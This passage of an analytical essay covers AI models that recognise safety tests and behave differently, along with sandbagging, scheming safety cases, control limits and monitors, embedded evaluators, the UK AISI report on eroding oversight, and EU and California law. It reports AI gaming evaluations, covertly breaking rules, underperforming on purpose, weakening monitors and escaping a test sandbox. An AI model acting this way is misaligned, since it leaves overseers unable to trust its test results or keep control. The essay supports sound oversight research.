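Unlike a drug, which behaves the same way in a trial as in a patient's home, Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when they were tested. In 2015, American regulators announced that the company had installed software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test 10,000 times would only have made regulators more confident in the wrong result, because the software would have detected the test each time.

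Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but language models have learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there is evidence that this changes their behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Apollo Research's work with OpenAI on preventing scheming. The researchers removed remarks from a model's reasoning that it was probably in a test, then let the model continue. Its covert behaviour (roughly, secret rule-breaking) increased. The speaker believed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had picked up its awareness mostly from training meant to align it, and an earlier experimental model from training meant to make it more capable. If that is right, a developer can't avoid the problem by dropping one kind of training.

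OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, including those of its model o3. In the Sonnet 4.5 case described earlier, misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's representation of being tested. If Anthropic had run 10,000 trials without suppression and seen no misaligned behaviour, the formula would have put the failure rate below 0.03%, more than 250 times lower than the rate with suppression.

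Anthropic did not trust one set of tests enough to include the full results in its safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests were scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Haiku had often written that it recognised them as tests. Because the suite consisted of many versions of only three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them when it didn't mention it. Leaving the results out was the right decision, but it left readers with no measurement of how the model would behave in such a situation.

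Testers outside the American companies see the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports on work by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. Its founders gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu a test developed by Anthropic, in which fictional events threaten a model's goals or its continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American ones. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it almost 80% of the time. Some of this may be due to the test itself, since stories in which a company is about to shut down an AI that happens to know a damaging secret are not very lifelike. The 80% isn't directly comparable with the 96% given earlier for Claude Mythos 5.2, which counts runs in which the model considered the possibility of a test.

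### What recognition does to the bound

Let a be the share of trials in which a model recognises the test, and suppose that it never misbehaves when it does. Only the other n(1 − a) trials then say anything about its behaviour in real use, and the bound becomes

p < 3 / (n(1 − a))

| Share of tests the model recognises | Bound after 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 80% | 0.15% |
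| 96% | 0.75% |
| 100% | None |

The loss of useful trials looks surprisingly mild. Even if a model recognised 96% of 10,000 tests, the tester would still have 400 useful trials, and she could get back to 10,000 by running 25 times as many tests.

The calculation assumes, however, that the model is equally likely to recognise every kind of test. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 trials are ordinary requests for recipes and code, and the other 500 give the model a chance to steal its own weights. If it recognises only those 500 as tests, a is just 5%, and the bound hardly changes. But the tester still doesn't know whether the model would steal its weights, which is what she wanted to find out. Dangerous situations are hard to stage convincingly, so the tests that matter most are probably the easiest to recognise.

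She also doesn't know a. She can count how often a model mentions a test, but Anthropic's doubts about Haiku were partly about tests it recognised without mentioning them.

Recognising a test isn't always harmful. A model might behave exactly as it would have anyway. Or, if it suspected tests just as often in real use, its good behaviour in tests would carry over, much as drivers slow down where they believe there may be a speed camera. A developer might even encourage this suspicion by running tests in the middle of real work. This would protect people only as long as the model couldn't tell the tests from the real work, and only where the prospect of being caught afterwards was enough to deter it.

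OpenAI has tried to make tests more like real use. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how the company replays earlier conversations, with privacy protections, and has a new model answer in place of the old one. For coding agents, it simulates the results of the model's actions rather than carrying them out. According to OpenAI, the method made its forecasts of misbehaviour more accurate, made models less likely to recognise that they were being tested, and uncovered a form of cheating called "calculator hacking" before release.

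A replay can include only the kinds of work people have already given to earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, a month after the company published the method, reports that when some of its staff tried a model trained to work for long periods, it failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems, but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole task rather than single steps. The earlier tests may have missed these failures because they were too short, whether or not the model recognised them as tests.

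### Adding up weak signals

No method described so far is reliable enough to use alone, so Nanda recommends layering them. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a hidden tendency to sabotage its work. An overseer has a behavioural test, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and a probe, each of which raises an alarm for 60% of such models and 20% of others. One alarm multiplies the odds of sabotage by 60/20, or 3. Three independent alarms multiply them by 27, from 1:99 to 27:99, which is a probability of 21%. That would surely justify delaying a release, though a single alarm would not. If the same odd phrase had set off all three alarms, they would count as only one, and the probability would be about 3%.

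A model's ability to recognise tests is a shared cause of this kind, and it produces false reassurance rather than false alarms. When a model recognises a test and behaves well, it passes and has nothing incriminating to write in its reasoning. Its activations may contain no sign of deception either, because at that moment it isn't deceiving anyone about what it is doing. An overseer with three clean results might therefore have only one independent piece of evidence. She would do better to combine evidence from different stages, such as training, testing and everyday use, and to check the activations for signs that the model thinks it is being tested.

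### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. The format suits opaque models because the main claim can be about harm instead of the model's internal states. For example, a developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause a disaster without determining whether it would try to.

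Google DeepMind made an argument of this type about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents outside reviewers' objections. One objection is that DeepMind asserted, without demonstrating it, that people would oversee AI systems inside the company at least as well as they oversee human employees. The reviewers add that DeepMind described its "default oversight" only in the abstract. Employees have caused severe harm in organisations with ordinary oversight. People are also likely to watch AI systems less closely than DeepMind assumed, because nobody can review everything the systems produce, staff come to trust them, and relaxing permissions saves time.

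The reviewers' most serious objection is that AI systems may write some of the monitors, tests and logs that people later use to oversee AI. A model acting to avoid detection could then weaken the oversight that the safety case relies on.

This shows why safety cases are useful, even though this one fared badly. A written argument makes the premise visible so that reviewers can challenge it, whereas someone who reads only test scores has no reason to think about who writes the logging software. But claims that a model is incapable of something dangerous have a weakness that better writing can't fix, because the tests behind them only work if the model tries its best. Cedar, the sandbagging model in the UK institute's game, would have looked harmless on such tests. These claims also stop being true as models improve, so a developer will eventually have to argue that a model is safe even though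 it could do great damage.

### Limiting what a model can do

An overseer can also make a model's beliefs and goals matter less by limiting what it can do. If a company lets an agent issue up to 200 refunds a day of at most $50 each, it can lose at most $10,000 a day in refunds, whether the agent is honest, confused or malicious. The limit works as long as the payment software enforces it and the agent cannot change it. The company does not need to understand the model's internal workings or assume that the agent behaves as it did in tests.

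Other measures deal with single steps. A monitor can block an action, undo it or have the model try again. Suppose a coding agent inserts a security flaw in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, three attempts will all contain the flaw only one time in a thousand, and a monitor that picks the least suspicious version will usually avoid it. Retrying doesn't help if the agent inserts the flaw every time, but a suspicious step that keeps recurring is a good reason to alert a person.

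These measures work best for narrow jobs. Nobody can put a dollar limit on the damage from an agent that does AI research, because its work may go into the next model. An agent that needed approval for every step would save its users little time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that tighter sandboxes help, but that it is hard to build a secure one for something much smarter than its builders. The article appeared a week after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face.

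### Giving outsiders more to examine

Companies have a strong interest in the outcome of their own tests, so regulators and customers may want somebody else to run them. People disagree about how much those outsiders need to see. In the paper on black-box audits discussed at the start, Stephen Casper and his co-authors argue that auditors who can only send queries will miss failures caused by unusual inputs. Auditors with the weights can search for such inputs systematically, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities and examine its activations. With documents and internal test results, they can also check how the developer reached its conclusions.

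The auditor Cathy O'Neil disagrees. In *black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), she writes that all five limitations Casper's group lists are wrong, including the idea that an auditor without inside access has to rely on rules of thumb. She describes the paper as the result of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia.

O'Neil's argument works well for algorithms that set insurance premiums. An auditor can run such an algorithm on thousands of real customers and count how often it overcharges one group, and the algorithm won't detect the audit. A frontier model, by contrast, takes any text as input, acts over long periods and may detect that it is being tested. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer restored both sandbaggers' hidden abilities. That training requires more than query access, so the result also supports Casper's position.

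Until recently, outside testers could often do little more than query a model. Testers told Axios that they sometimes got days instead of weeks with a new model, and that several groups had to share one connection with a usage cap. Chan noted that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without its usual safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered questions about its safety practices. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

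After the Hugging Face incident, complaints about external testing shifted from how little time evaluators had to how late they arrived. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor months before any release. Many risks also depend on the company, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo therefore wanted evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

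Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something like this in September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up such evaluation. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the team as six people with company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face cautioned that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

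OpenAI's version arrived on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and covers matters such as conflicts of interest, disputes and publication delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its staff will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. They will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

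| Arrangement | What the outsiders get | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Queries to two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve the published text |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people on site with internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months, covering training, testing and internal use | Access only within an agreed scope |
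| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six weeks on site, reviewing alignment tests | Covers tests carried out after the main training |

Sam Altman had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, particularly because OpenAI didn't have to invite them. Both points seem fair. A six-week pilot is long enough to find out whether a set of tests is badly designed, but too short to follow a model from the start of training to release.

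Deeper access also means that assessors' conclusions can rest on evidence the public can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence removed. It added that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. This is still better than having to trust Anthropic's judgement. Apollo negotiated a right similar to METR's, to explain publicly what it could and couldn't examine at OpenAI.

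Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Even if it succeeded completely, evaluators still couldn't read the models, because Anthropic can't read them either. But they could catch a company that ignored its own warnings or misreported its results.

### How today's oversight could erode

All of these arrangements depend on the models continuing to leave useful evidence. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues survey what might take that evidence away. They reviewed the research and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups. They examined five sources of evidence and identified more than twenty ways these sources could deteriorate.

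| Source of evidence | What it offers now | How it could erode |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Tests before release, and a record of actions in use | Models recognise tests, and harmful actions come to look like ordinary ones |
| Written reasoning | The most informative source for monitors | Models reason in hidden internal states instead |
| Activations and circuits | Simple probes, already in some products, and more advanced tools for audits | Models use concepts that people lack |
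| Memory | Notes in text that people can read | Models store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their weights while in use |
| Honesty training | Models that confess to misbehaviour or help to monitor others | Models are honest in training but not in use |

Memory has received less attention than the others. The Hugging Face investigators could read the agents' messages and files only because both were in text. A model whose weights changed after every session would pose a different problem, because the version an auditor approved would no longer exist after the next session.

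UK AISI's summary *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* emphasises that current oversight methods largely work well on current models. Its concern is that they depend on properties that nobody guaranteed, such as models reasoning in text and having a limited ability to game tests. The institute concludes that these properties are likely to erode unless developers intervene, and that newer methods aren't ready to replace the current ones.

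The argument relies on there being many threats, each uncertain. If oversight could deteriorate in twenty independent ways, each with a 10% chance, there would be an 88% chance of at least one happening. But an overseer who loses one source of evidence may still have others. It would be more worrying if the threats shared a cause. A more capable model may become better at recognising tests, reasoning silently and disguising its actions, all at once. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, considers this general growth in ability the main problem, while the more specific threats may be easier to prevent.

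The experts disagreed about several important questions, including whether hidden reasoning will replace reasoning in text, whether watching and blocking actions will be enough to prevent harm, and whether a model's behaviour in a test designed to tempt it is evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The ratings of likelihood and severity are the institute's judgements. "Likely", for example, means a 55–75% chance, and refers only to the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. The ratings don't apply to models far more capable than people.

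Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers measure and report changes in how easy their models are to oversee, design systems to preserve the evidence, and invest in methods that could replace any evidence they lose. Not all of the experts necessarily endorse this advice. Measurement should come first, because it takes little effort and the other two steps depend on it. The institute warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these properties. A developer could start by publishing, with each release, how often the model recognised that it was being tested and how its behaviour changed when it did.

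### What the law asks for

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires anyone to understand how a model works. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, in two articles about "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. An employer could arguably interpret an applicant's score of 70 correctly without knowing which weights produced it, if she knew that 70% of applicants with that score did well in the job and that the figure was unreliable for people over 60.

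Article 86 gives people seriously affected by such a decision the right to ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might answer that its model produced a risk score, that the applicant's debts were high compared with her income, and that a member of staff confirmed the refusal. If the model was a neural network, the statement about her debts could be a story of the kind Hinton described, and Article 86 doesn't specify how to check it.

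Neither article has much practical effect yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for some systems. Article 13 imposes one of those duties. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it applies only to decisions that use high-risk systems, so people will probably have little use for it before the end of 2027.

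A frontier model isn't high-risk in this sense until somebody puts it to such a use. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign the safety part of the code agree to assess and reduce the most serious risks, to use outside evaluators in many cases, and to justify to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. As Constantin noted, they also have to file evaluations of how monitorable their models are. Of all these rules, this requirement comes closest to covering how much of a model people can read, but companies only have to report what they find, without having to meet a minimum standard.

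California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* explains that these developers must also assess such risks from their internal use of models and send the state quarterly summaries. The article describes gaps in the public record of who is responsible. For example, the record lists a role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw the approval.

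SB 53 also requires developers to report certain critical incidents. For example, they must report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. The law doesn't require developers to have a method that can detect such deception, so a developer that was successfully deceived wouldn't know to report it.
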